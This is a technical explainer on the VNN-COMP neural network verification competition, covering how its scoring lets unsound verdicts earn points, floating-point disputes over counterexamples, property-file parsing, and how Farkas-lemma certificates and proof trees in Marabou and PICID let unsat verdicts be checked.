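For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one tool answers sat and another unsat, the first must supply a counterexample. The organisers run it through ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the counterexample violates the property, every tool that answered unsat loses 150 points; otherwise, the tool that supplied it can lose 150 points. When no tool supplies a working counterexample, unsat counts as correct.

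Under these scoring rules, a verifier can gain points on average by guessing. An answer that is penalized with probability p earns 10(1 − p) − 150p points on average, which is positive when p is below 1/16, or 6.25%. A false unsat is penalized only if a rival finds a counterexample. Suppose a property has a 30% chance of being false, and rivals find counterexamples to only one in ten false properties. Answering unsat is then penalized 3% of the time and earns 5.2 points on average.

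The ranking also limits how much a tool can lose on each benchmark. The organisers convert points into a percentage of the best tool's points and count a negative total as zero. According to Ladner and colleagues, NeuralSAT correctly solved 963 of the 1,080 problems in safeNLP, a benchmark about classifying sentences, and gave 86 wrong answers. The first 65 wrong answers cancelled all its points, so the other 21 did not lower its score further. Still, NeuralSAT would have finished third overall instead of fourth if it had answered "unknown" each time it was wrong.

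### False proofs that nobody refutes

The organisers can catch a false unsat verdict only when another tool refutes it, so a guess based on sampling can score as many points as a proof. SobolBox's developer calls its unsat verdicts unsound, but in 2026 the tool received 10 points for each of 204 of them. Other tools proved at least 195 of the same properties, so nearly all of these verdicts are probably true. SobolBox would have received the same points for a false unsat verdict on a problem that no other tool could solve.

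ACT's results on vision transformers are harder to judge. It answered unsat on all 200 problems in that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and Vibecheck on 111. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received the full 100 points. Scores are scaled relative to the best tool, so α,β-CROWN received 61.5.

Nobody has shown that any of ACT's 200 answers is false, and its method may suit these networks. But there are reasons for caution. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the problems for which an attack found a counterexample, and they warn that the remaining problems may not expose unsound verifiers. Marabou's unsound proofs in 2023 also concerned vision transformers. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of image classifiers with 100 classes, ACT proved only 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. A checkable proof for a vision-transformer problem would settle whether ACT's answer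 to that problem is correct.

Even when counterexamples exist, most do not test a verifier's proving code. SuperSimple, the baseline entrant, uses a basic search that follows the slope of the margin. It found 1,007 counterexamples in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, found 1,182. A basic search is therefore enough for about 85% of the properties that α,β-CROWN refuted, and a verifier that starts with one never runs its proving code on them.

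### Counterexamples that hold on only one machine

In 2025, the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property while the verifier was running but, because of floating-point rounding, not when they replayed the same input on different hardware. Suppose a property is violated when a certain output is zero or less. For one input, the verifier's graphics processor might compute −0.0000002 and the organisers' processor 0.0000003, so the input would be a counterexample only on the verifier's machine.

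The organisers had not noticed this problem in earlier years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore gives two sets of results. The first accepts a counterexample only if it violates the property exactly in the organisers' environment, and the second allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

| Tool | Errors with no tolerance | Errors with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | Unsat verdicts no longer counted as correct |
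|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 382 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 12 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum had no errors in either set. No tool's number of sat results changed, and each tool's number of unsat results fell by exactly as many errors as it gained. All 433 additional errors were therefore unsat verdicts that had counted as correct under the stricter check.

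SobolBox accounts for most of them, having lost credit on 382 problems. α,β-CROWN and nnenum gained no errors, so neither had answered unsat on any of the affected problems. The remaining four tools lost only 51 unsat verdicts between them. On at least 331 of those 382 problems, therefore, SobolBox was the only tool to answer unsat. Most of these verdicts were probably wrong guesses, or true only by a tiny margin. With no tolerance, they had counted towards SobolBox's 1,122 unsat results, more than PyRAT's 1,074.

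A tolerance can also make a verifier lose points for a correct proof. If a property requires an output to stay above zero and the lowest value it can reach is 0.0000004, the property holds and unsat is the right answer. But with a tolerance of 0.000001, the input that produces 0.0000004 counts as a counterexample, and the verifier with the correct proof loses 150 points.

Ladner and colleagues describe the rule that replaced this tolerance in 2026. The input must lie exactly within the permitted range. The organisers then compute the network's output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor, and three outcomes are possible:

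- If the output violates the property exactly, the sat answer is correct and any unsat answer is wrong.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns 10 points, but its counterexample does not count against tools that answered unsat.
- If the output misses by more than that, or the input lies outside the range, the tool loses 150 points.

The new tolerance is a hundred times larger than the one used in 2025, but it can only protect a tool from a penalty. Two tools can now give opposite answers to the same problem and both earn 10 points, although one of them must be wrong about the real-number model. A tool also avoids a penalty for a false proof if other tools find only counterexamples that narrowly miss being valid.

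The rule also does not remove the mismatch between the real-number model and the network that runs. A verifier can lose 150 points for a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic if rounding in ONNX Runtime pushes an output across the limit. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Specifying which software to use makes the decision repeatable, but a borderline counterexample may still be valid on some machines and not on others.

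### What the 2026 error counts contain

The official error count for 2026 combines wrong verdicts with sat answers whose counterexample was missing or invalid. Of these errors, only false proofs, in which a verifier claims that a property holds when it doesn't, matter to someone relying on a certificate.

The table lists the tools in order of final place. The last two columns cover the test benchmarks described earlier, SAT ReLU (100 problems) and SoundnessBench (60 problems). A dash means that Ladner and colleagues list no result.

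| Tool | Errors in the main track | SAT ReLU, right / wrong | SoundnessBench, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 100 / 0 | 59 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | 0 | 100 / 0 | 53 / 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 89 / 0 | 21 / 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 100 / 0 | 27 / 8 |
| NNV | 0 | 50 / 0 | – |
| CORA | 1 | 99 / 1 | 14 / 0 |
| Bright | 0 | 100 / 0 | – |
| n2v | 0 | 50 / 0 | 14 / 0 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 65 / 14 | 11 / 0 |
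| ACT | 10 | 51 / 0 | – |
| nnenum | 58 | 31 / 0 | – |
| SobolBox | 2 | 49 / 0 | – |
| Agate | 955 | 1 / 42 | – |

Agate accounts for 84% of the errors. The organisers accepted none of its counterexamples, and the bug in its output code described earlier explains most or all of its penalties. ACT's three errors on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks were also false alarms, since other tools proved those properties. ACT's other seven errors were on problems with known counterexamples, where it may have given either a false proof or an invalid counterexample.

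SafeNLP accounts for 86 of NeuralSAT's errors and 54 of nnenum's. These were probably invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. SuperSimple's basic search found a counterexample to every false property in that benchmark, usually in a fraction of a second, so a false proof would mean that a much stronger tool had missed an easy one. A rule change may also have contributed, because in 2026 the organisers stopped accepting inputs that lay slightly outside the permitted range. The benchmark was already in the 2025 competition, where nnenum had no errors and NeuralSAT had at most 17 across the whole main track. Both annual reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code.

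SobolBox's two errors were on networks that generate images, again on problems with known counterexamples. The tool may have missed the counterexamples and reported unsat, or submitted invalid ones.

On SAT ReLU, four tools solved all 100 problems, including the 50 that could have exposed a false proof. SuperSimple made all 14 of its errors here. They could be false proofs caused by rounding, since solutions to these problems have no margin, or the tool could have submitted points that narrowly missed a solution.

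On SoundnessBench, five tools each proved 14 properties, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 of the other 46. α,β-CROWN's only error in the main track was therefore on its own team's benchmark. That error and NeuralSAT's eight could be false proofs, which SoundnessBench is meant to expose, or rejected counterexamples. The organisers publish each tool's answers, so a buyer who depends on one of these verifiers can look up the individual cases.

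The yearly totals do not show whether verifiers are becoming more reliable, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks and seven tools in 2025 to 24 benchmarks and 13 tools in 2026, and the rule for accepting counterexamples changed. SobolBox's errors fell from 55 to two, but it also returned far fewer unsat results. Verifiers also disagreed in earlier competitions, including in the 13 cases from 2021 that Elsaleh and Katz analysed.

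### A verifier written with an AI coding tool

Vibecheck finished second in 2026 with 2,278.6 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of PyRAT with 1,813.6. Among tools with no listed errors, it solved the most problems. Its developers, Wehbe and Bak, describe it as "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI model what to build instead of writing the code by hand. They used Claude Code, mostly with Opus 4.8. Their entry in the competition report describes the techniques Vibecheck combines but not how they checked that the code is correct.

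The organisers could run each of Vibecheck's 1,161 counterexamples, but its 1,947 unsat results depend on the quality of its code. The competition offers some evidence for the unsat results, since Vibecheck made no errors on SAT ReLU or SoundnessBench and did not prove more properties than α,β-CROWN on any main-track benchmark. An unsound verifier might be expected to report surprisingly many proofs on at least one benchmark, as Marabou did on vision transformers.

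This is still evidence about particular settings and problems. In Tsao and Talbot's tests, α,β-CROWN gave false proofs on SAT ReLU networks when its quick search was switched off, and such a search could also hide a fault in Vibecheck.

Its success also makes a verifier's reputation less useful to buyers. If two people can build a leading tool in two months, vendors may increasingly use verifiers with no track record or build their own. Buyers could not wait for several years of competition results before deciding whether to trust each one.

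### One property file, different readings

Two verifiers can return different results without either making a mathematical mistake if they parse the property differently. A VNN-LIB file specifies the conditions a counterexample must meet. For a classifier with three classes, these might be that the input lies within the radius and that the second or third class scores at least as high as the first. If a parser mistook this "or" for "and", the verifier would search for an input on which both classes score at least as high as the first. It could correctly prove that no such input exists and report unsat, even though the network is not robust.

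Version 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, the input language of many logic solvers, and each team wrote its own parser for it. Small differences between parsers can matter because, for example, a tie is a counterexample if a rival class only has to score as high as the correct class, but not if it has to score higher. Agate's parser did not support strict inequalities, such as "scores higher than", when the tool entered the 2026 competition.

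The format also limited which properties people could state. LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering an aircraft on a taxiway, needed a property that related the network's output to its input. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express this property, so the benchmark's networks have added connections that carry the inputs to the output layer. A power-grid benchmark has sine and cosine functions built into its networks for a similar reason. In such cases, part of the property is in the network file, so someone who reads only the property file cannot tell what the verifier has proved.

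VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and strict typing rules. Parsers are available for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. It allows nonlinear operations and lets one property refer to several networks, so a buyer could ask, for example, whether a compressed network always gives nearly the same output as the original.

Every benchmark in the 2026 main track included a version of its properties in the new format, version 2.0. Most tools could read it, and they used the old format when they did not recognise something. The organisers want to use only version 2.0 in 2027. Shared parsers should prevent many misunderstandings, but a fault in a widely used one could make several verifiers misread a file in the same way.

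### Reading a competition result

A verifier's place in the competition mostly reflects how many problems it can solve in the time allowed. The developers also choose the settings. NNV's team adapts its approach to each benchmark, for example, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. A vendor who cites a competition result may have run the verifier with different settings, in which case the result may not apply to the vendor's run.

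Many of the people who run VNN-COMP also develop tools that compete in it. Its general chairs are Stanley Bak, whose group entered nnenum and Vibecheck in 2026, and Taylor Johnson, whose group entered NNV and n2v. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and the participants voted on which to include. These overlaps are common in a small research field, and outsiders can check the results because the organisers publish the problems, the answers and the scoring scripts. In 2026 they also published the software that runs the evaluation.

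Both *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues propose more rigorous tests of soundness. They also suggest judging verdicts against known answers, which would catch a false proof on SoundnessBench even if no competitor found the planted counterexample. For ordinary networks, where the answer is unknown, both reports propose the longer-term goal of requiring a proof with every unsat verdict. The organisers could then reject an unsupported verdict without waiting for a competitor to refute it.

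## How a proof of robustness is built and checked

Requiring a proof with every unsat verdict makes sense only if checking a proof takes much less work than finding it. Many problems have this property. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. A neural network verifier has to choose which neurons to split on and solve a linear problem in each case, while the checker only adds up inequalities that the verifier has already chosen.

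### Farkas' lemma

Once a verifier has fixed the sign of every undecided neuron's input, the network is linear, and a counterexample would have to satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Solvers write such a list as Ax ≤ b, where x holds the unknowns and each row of A, with the matching entry of b, is one inequality. Farkas' lemma, named after the Hungarian mathematician Gyula Farkas, gives the exact condition under which no x satisfies them all:

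Ax ≤ b has no solution exactly when some list of multipliers y ≥ 0 gives yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

If we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, every unknown cancels, leaving the false inequality "0 ≤ a negative number".

One direction of the lemma is easy to prove, because an x that satisfied every inequality would also satisfy their sum, and nothing satisfies 0 ≤ −0.5. A checker relies only on this direction. The other direction guarantees that multipliers exist whenever the system has no solution, so a verifier can always find a certificate for a true verdict about a linear system. Gokavarapu (2025) adds in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* that if all the coefficients are fractions, the multipliers can be fractions too.

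The multipliers must not be negative, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. For example, x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 1 both hold at x = 0, but multipliers of 1 and −1 would combine them into 0 ≤ −1.

### A certificate for the tiny network

The tiny network from the first section has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, the neurons h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. A counterexample is an input with m ≤ 0, which means h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5.

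If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₁ = x₁ − x₂ and h₂ = 0. A counterexample would have to satisfy these three inequalities:

x₁ ≤ 1

−x₂ ≤ 0

−(x₁ − x₂) ≤ −1.5

With all three multipliers equal to 1, the left sides cancel and the sum is 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible, so this case contains no counterexample. The case x₂ ≥ x₁ works the same way with the inputs swapped. The whole proof is one split and six multipliers, all equal to 1.

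Changing the third multiplier to 0.5 makes the sum 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 0.25. The unknowns no longer cancel, so the checker rejects the certificate. The new inequality isn't a contradiction, since it holds whenever x₁ = x₂.

If a counterexample exists, nobody can forge a certificate that passes the arithmetic check. For example, if the constant in the margin is 0.8 instead of 1.5, the input (1, 0) is a counterexample and satisfies all the inequalities for its case. It therefore satisfies every sum of them with non-negative multipliers, so none of those sums can be a contradiction.

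### Multipliers that are slightly wrong

A solver that computes in floating point may return 1, 1 and 0.999 instead of three ones. The sum is then

0.001(x₁ − x₂) ≤ −0.4985.

A checker that requires exact cancellation would reject this certificate, although the proof is essentially right. On the box, x₁ − x₂ is at least −1, so the left side is at least −0.001 and the inequality cannot hold. A checker that uses the bounds on each input can therefore accept the certificate. Neumaier and Shcherbina's method, described earlier, uses the same worst-case substitution.

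Isac and colleagues built this substitution into their version of the lemma. They write the linear part of the problem as equations, together with a lower and an upper limit for every variable. The multipliers of equations may have either sign. Suppose that multiplying and adding the equations gives

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ = 0.

The checker computes the largest possible value of the left side, using the upper limit of each variable whose coefficient is positive and the lower limit of each variable whose coefficient is negative. If this value is below zero, the equation cannot hold. The certificate needs one number for each equation and none for the limits.

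For the tiny network, let z be the input of the first neuron and let a = h₁ − z be the amount by which its output exceeds its input. Three equations are enough for the case x₁ ≥ x₂:

x₁ − x₂ − z = 0

z + a − h₁ = 0

h₁ + h₂ + m − 1.5 = 0

Their sum is x₁ − x₂ + a + h₂ + m − 1.5 = 0. In this case, x₁ is at most 1 and x₂ is at least 0. The first neuron is active, so a is at most 0, and the second is inactive, so h₂ is at most 0. A counterexample also needs m to be at most 0. The left side is therefore at most 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, the same contradiction as before.

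The extra variable a makes splitting simpler. To declare a neuron active, the solver only has to set the upper limit of a and the lower limit of z to zero. The list of equations stays the same throughout the search, so every certificate refers to the same list.

### A shorter proof of the same verdict

The tiny network also has a proof without any split. The triangle relaxation gives h₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and h₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2 on the whole box. Together with the condition for a counterexample, these become:

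h₁ − z/2 ≤ 0.5

h₂ + z/2 ≤ 0.5

−h₁ − h₂ ≤ −1.5

Multipliers of 1, 1 and 1 again give 0 ≤ −0.5, so one certificate now covers both cases.

This saving requires extra checking, because the first two inequalities are not in the network file. They are valid only if z lies between −1 and 1, so the checker needs evidence of those limits. For derived limits, Gokavarapu uses a second type of certificate, in which non-negative multipliers combine known inequalities into the desired one instead of a contradiction. Here, adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, which is the upper limit on z. The checker must also include the triangle rule and confirm that the proof applies it correctly, whereas the proof by cases needs only the definition of ReLU.

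Verifiers based on bound propagation, such as CROWN, could produce proofs of this kind because they already compute the multipliers. When the straight lines are too loose and the verifier has to split the problem into cases, a proof can use the triangle rule within each case.

### Trees of cases

Splitting on more neurons produces a tree. The root is the original question, each split divides a question into two narrower ones, and each leaf has a certificate that its case contains no counterexample.

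Isac and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons in series. The first has input b₁ = x₁ − x₂ and output f₁. The second has input b₂ = −2f₁, and its output f₂ is the output of the network. The input x₁ ranges from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. The question is whether the output can lie between 0.25 and 0.5. Their proof tree has three leaves:

- If the first neuron is inactive, b₁ is at most 0. The first equation can be written −x₁ + x₂ + b₁ = 0, and its left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1.
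- If the first neuron is active and the second inactive, f₂ is 0, which contradicts the lower limit of 0.25.
- If both are active, b₂ is at least 0. The equations combine into −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b₂ = 0, whose left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2.

No case allows an output in the range, so the verdict is unsat.

The multipliers for the third leaf come from the search. The solver derives b₁ ≥ 1 from b₁ = x₁ − x₂, then f₁ ≥ 1 from f₁ = b₁, and then b₂ ≤ −2 from b₂ = −2f₁. At each step it records which combination of the original equations gives the new limit. For b₂ ≤ −2, the multipliers are −2 for the first equation, −2 for the second and 1 for the third. With these multipliers, the equations add up to b₂ = −2x₁ + 2x₂, so the proof doesn't need the intermediate limits.

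This bookkeeping keeps the proof small. A run may tighten limits many thousands of times, and storing an argument for each would use a lot of memory, so Isac and colleagues store only two lists of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. When the solver finds a contradiction, it subtracts one list from the other to get the certificate.

### Lemmas for limits that depend on a ReLU

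The two neurons in series need no splits. Since b₁ is at least 1, the first neuron is always active and f₁ is at least 1. Then b₂ is at most −2, so the second neuron is always inactive and f₂ is 0, which contradicts the lower limit of 0.25. Verifiers rely heavily on such reasoning because each split they avoid can eliminate a large part of the search.

Farkas' lemma does not cover the step from b₂ ≤ −2 to f₂ = 0. The linear constraints include f₂ ≥ 0 and f₂ ≥ b₂, but neither puts an upper limit on f₂. The step depends on how ReLU works, so the proof has to include that step as a separate lemma.

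In *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a lemma contains a causing bound, here b₂ ≤ −2; a derived bound, here f₂ ≤ 0; the multipliers that prove the causing bound; and the name of the rule that gives the derived bound from the causing bound. The developers agree on the permitted rules in advance and build them into the checker. After accepting the lemma, the checker may use the derived bound at that point in the tree and everywhere below it.

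The tiny network's proof also needs a lemma, h₂ ≤ 0, which the earlier certificate used in the case x₁ ≥ x₂. The causing bound is −z ≤ 0, where −z is the second neuron's input.

Many lemmas are unnecessary, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how to remove them by working backwards from each contradiction. The final sum uses the upper limit of each variable with a positive coefficient and the lower limit of each variable with a negative one, so the only lemmas needed are those that supplied these limits and any that their own proofs use. In the sum x₁ − x₂ + a + h₂ + m − 1.5, for example, the lemma h₂ ≤ 0 is needed, but a lemma about h₁ would not be, because h₁ has cancelled. The lemmas are numbered in the order the solver derived them, and the analysis lets each one depend only on earlier ones, which prevents circular arguments.

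The same analysis identifies the splits that a contradiction depends on. In the three-leaf example, the contradiction f₂ = 0 depends on the second neuron being inactive but not on the state of the first, so the verifier can conclude that the second neuron must be active in any counterexample. The other two leaves show that the first neuron must be active and that at least one of the two neurons must be inactive. These three statements contradict each other, which again proves unsat. PICID, a verifier built on Marabou, records its proofs as a sequence of such logical steps in Alethe, a standard format for SMT solvers.

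A proof can also leave more work to the checker. Duong and colleagues designed a format that records only the tree of neuron states, so that different verifiers can produce it. The proofs are shorter and easier to produce, but the checker must establish that each leaf contains no counterexample, which takes a solver instead of simple arithmetic.

### What the checker has to confirm

A tree proof can be wrong even if every certificate at its leaves is correct. The altered network with margin m = 1.5 − h₁ − 2h₂ is not robust, because its margin is −0.5 at (0, 1), but a forger can write a proof of its robustness that has only one flaw. The table lists the checks that a checker for a tree proof must make, each with a forgery that would pass without it.

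| Check | Forgery on the altered network |
|---|---|
| The constraints at the root match the network and property files | Gives h₂ the weight 1 instead of 2 |
| The cases at each split cover every possibility | Leaves out the case x₁ < x₂ |
| Each leaf uses only constraints that apply there | Adds x₂ ≤ 0.7 in the case x₁ < x₂ |
| Each lemma follows by a permitted rule from limits already proved | States h₂ ≤ 0.7 without deriving it |
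| The multipliers at each leaf give a genuine contradiction | Turns the true sum 0 ≤ 0.5 into 0 ≤ −0.5 with negative multipliers |

For a split on a ReLU neuron, the second check only has to confirm that one case covers neuron inputs of at least zero and the other covers inputs of at most zero. The cases overlap harmlessly at zero. If a verifier splits the input box instead, the checker has to confirm that the smaller boxes leave no gaps. Gokavarapu (2025) proves in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* that if the splits cover the region and every leaf has a valid certificate, the property holds for the whole region.

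A classifier with more than two classes adds another set of cases, because the proof must rule out every rival class.

The first check in the table takes more than arithmetic, because the checker must read the network file, work out what each layer does and derive the equations independently of the verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) describes what can go wrong, such as a different convention for padding the edges of an image or an error in exporting the network. In either case, a valid certificate would apply to a different computation from the intended one. TorchLean is a framework in the proof language Lean that checks certificates from outside tools against its own formal description of the network.

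Marabou simplifies the problem before it starts recording the proof, and neither the 2022 version nor PICID covers that step. If Marabou wrongly deleted a neuron during simplification, as in the earlier example of a solver's tolerance, the verdict could be false even if every later step of the proof were correct. A checker that starts from the simplified problem would accept the proof.

The property file needs the same care, especially with ties. If a tie counts as robust, a counterexample needs m < 0, but a certificate of the type above uses ≤ rather than <. Gokavarapu's examples avoid this problem by refuting a slightly stronger condition. But refuting m ≤ −0.1, for example, doesn't rule out a margin of −0.05. The checker must therefore compare the condition that the proof refutes with the one in the property file.

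### The cost of a check, and exact fractions

To check a leaf, the program multiplies each non-zero coefficient by its row's multiplier and adds the results. Gokavarapu shows that the checking time grows in proportion to the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The first certificate for the tiny network has only four coefficients on the left. A layer that connects 1,000 neurons to 1,000 others has a million weights, so including all its equations takes about a million multiplications, roughly as many as running the layer once. Finding the multipliers takes longer because the solver usually needs many rounds of such arithmetic.

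If a system of linear inequalities in d unknowns has no solution, some certificate proves this using at most d + 1 of the inequalities, however many the system contains. The tiny network's certificate reaches this limit, with three inequalities in two unknowns. A solver may return a longer certificate, and shortening it requires solving another linear problem.

The number of leaves can be a much bigger obstacle. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits. A tree with 20 full levels of splits has more than a million leaves, so the whole proof may take a long time to check even though each leaf is easy.

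A checker can avoid rounding by computing with exact fractions. Every ordinary floating-point number is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The float32 number closest to 0.1, for example, is exactly 13,421,773/2²⁷. The checker can therefore read the weights and the solver's multipliers without changing them. Adding and multiplying fractions gives more fractions, so nothing needs rounding. The check needs no division. The multipliers 1, 1 and 0.999 can become 1,000, 1,000 and 999, because multiplying them all by the same positive number does not affect a contradiction.

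The multipliers still contain the solver's rounding errors, but these cannot make the checker accept a false verdict. At worst, inaccurate multipliers fail to produce a contradiction, and the checker rejects the leaf. Isac and colleagues suggest sending such a leaf to an SMT solver that computes exactly, then inserting that solver's proof into the tree. This is practical because a leaf is usually much simpler than the original problem.

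An exact check establishes robustness for the real-number model, but the deployed network rounds. The certificate can also give a lower bound on the margin m. On the tiny network, replacing the condition m ≤ 0 with m ≤ t changes the final sum from 0 ≤ −0.5 to 0 ≤ −0.5 + t. This is still a contradiction for every t below 0.5, so the same multipliers prove that the margin is at least 0.5. A buyer who needs a margin above 0.003 to allow for rounding on the chip could use the existing proof, after rechecking any lemmas that relied on m ≤ 0.

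### Sigmoid, softmax and other curves

Splitting into cases works for any function made of straight pieces. Max pooling, for example, outputs the largest of several values, so the proof needs one case for each value that could be the largest. Isac and colleagues left curved functions such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), for future work, and PICID supports only ReLU.

A curve never becomes a straight line, however often the verifier splits. The proof has to enclose it between lines, and the checker has to confirm that the lines are valid. For t between 0 and 1, the sigmoid satisfies

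0.5 + 0.23t ≤ sigmoid(t) ≤ 0.5 + 0.25t.

The curve bends downwards on this range, so it lies below its tangent at 0, which is the upper line. It also lies above the straight line between its end points, so the lower line is valid if sigmoid(1) is at least 0.73. Although sigmoid(1) is e/(1 + e), which is irrational, the checker can confirm this using only fractions. The condition holds if e is at least 0.73/0.27, or about 2.704. The first five terms of the series for e, 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24, add up to more than 2.708, and the remaining terms are all positive, so e is above the required value.

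With such lines, the rest of the proof is linear and Farkas certificates work as before. The checker has to be larger, though, because it needs facts about the exponential function and the shape of each curve. The lines also leave a gap, 0.02 wide at t = 1 in this example. Splitting the range narrows the gap, so a proof is possible when the margin stays clearly above zero, but it may need many more leaves.

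Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. A proof can skip softmax when it is the last layer of a classifier, because it keeps the scores in the same order and the verifier can compare them directly. Vision transformers also use softmax in their inner layers, where each output depends on every score in the list, so a bounding rule has to work in many dimensions at once. The network then multiplies these outputs by other values that also vary with the input. A checker for ACT's 200 vision-transformer verdicts would therefore need rules for both softmax and products. One such rule for products is that if p and q both lie between 0 and 1, pq is at least p + q − 1, because (1 − p)(1 − q) cannot be negative.

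## Verifiers that produce proofs, and what the proofs cost

In 2022, Isac and colleagues made Marabou the first verifier to produce proofs built from splits, lemmas and Farkas certificates. The proofs use Marabou's own format, and the same team wrote a checker for them.

The new version of Marabou was tested on 180 queries about the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons and about 13,000 parameters each. It returned unsat for 113 queries. The proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per query, and 99.99% of the leaves had a correct certificate. A slower SMT solver confirmed that the leaves with incorrect certificates, probably around 150, contained no counterexample, so Marabou's unsat verdicts were all correct.

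Rounding probably caused the bad certificates, since Marabou computes its multipliers in floating point. When Isac and colleagues reran the benchmark for their work on proof minimisation, a proof failed on only one query, and they suspect that Marabou is numerically unstable there. The failures were concentrated, which matters because a single bad leaf leaves the whole verdict unproved. If one leaf in 10,000 failed at random instead, about seven in ten proofs of this length would contain one.

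### Shrinking Marabou's proofs

Memory was a bigger problem than bad certificates. On the ACAS Xu queries that every tested version of Marabou solved, the average proof held 302,000 lists of multipliers, counting both leaves and lemmas. Each list has one entry per equation, and an ACAS Xu network, with 13,000 parameters, needs about 600 equations. The average proof could therefore contain up to 180 million numbers, although many are zero. Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries when it had 16 gigabytes.

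Most of the lemmas turned out to be unnecessary. The minimisation method first uses the backward analysis described earlier to drop every lemma that no contradiction uses. It then looks for lemmas that the proof uses but doesn't need. A counterexample would make a certain sum zero, so a leaf is contradictory if that sum can never reach zero. For example, if the largest possible value of the sum is −2, and removing a lemma would raise it to −1, the contradiction still holds and the lemma can be removed. The program removes the lemmas that contribute least first and stops before the largest possible value reaches zero.

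The table shows the averages before and after both steps. Cersyve concerns control systems, and MaxLeaky is a small network with max pooling and a variant of ReLU.

| Benchmark | Lists of multipliers per proof | Checking time (seconds) | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,000 → 53,000 | 66 → 8 | +10.7% |
| Cersyve | 164,000 → 51,000 | 14 → 3 | +6.9% |
| CORA (handwritten digits) | 49,000 → 9,000 | 1,633 → 266 | +23.9% |
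| SafeNLP | 55,000 → 10,000 | 5.9 → 1.0 | +1.7% |
| Robot navigation | 26,000 → 8,000 | 0.3 → 0.1 | +5.4% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,000 → 35,000 | 2.7 → 1.9 | −1.9% |

The first step accounts for most of the reduction. Used alone on ACAS Xu, it ended the memory failures and raised the number of unsat verdicts from 82 to 107. Adding the second step made the proofs even smaller, but Marabou then returned only 104 unsat verdicts, because the extra analysis takes time and some queries ran out of memory again.

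These percentages compare two versions of Marabou that both write proofs, so they don't measure the overhead of proof production itself. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* points out that a verifier also has to switch off any optimisation that its proof format cannot express. None of these studies measures how much this slows Marabou.

### Proofs in a standard format

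PICID, the verifier that writes its proofs in the Alethe format, combines Marabou with CaDiCaL, a SAT solver, which decides whether a formula with true-or-false variables has a solution. Each variable stands for the state of a neuron. CaDiCaL manages the case splits, Marabou does the arithmetic within each case, and PICID merges their records into one proof.

Before writing a certificate, PICID tests whether the multipliers give a contradiction. If they don't, it marks the step as a hole, a step the proof leaves unjustified. Isac and colleagues checked the finished proofs with Carcara, an independent program that uses exact arithmetic. The table gives their results on one processor core, with times averaged over the queries that all the tested tools solved.

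| Benchmark | Unsat verdicts | Proofs accepted | Proofs with holes | Proofs rejected | Verification (seconds) | Checking (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98 | 97 | 1 | 0 | 256 | 173 |
| Cersyve | 9 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 90 | 80 |
| SafeNLP | 249 | 203 | 0 | 0 | 19 | 50 |
| MNIST | 212 | 204 | 0 | 0 | 58 | 9 |

Carcara accepted 510 of the 514 proofs it finished checking, or 99.2%. PICID's developers report a rate above 99.9%, which does not match these counts. Another 54 unsat verdicts have no checked proof. For some, PICID settled the query while simplifying it, before it began recording a proof. For others, Carcara ran out of time or memory.

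On one Cersyve query, PICID returned unsat although Marabou found a counterexample. PICID's proof had holes, so a buyer who insisted on a complete proof would have rejected the verdict. The holes also showed which cases could contain the error.

PICID solved unsat queries 2.5 to 6 times faster than the proof-writing version of Marabou, partly because it uses the proofs during the search to rule out other cases that share the splits behind a contradiction. The time this saves offsets some of the work of producing the proofs.

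Running PICID on 16 cores cut the average verification time on ACAS Xu from 256 to 147 seconds, but the proof-checking time rose from 173 to 329 seconds. Its developers suspect that the parallel searches prove many of the same facts separately because they do not share results.

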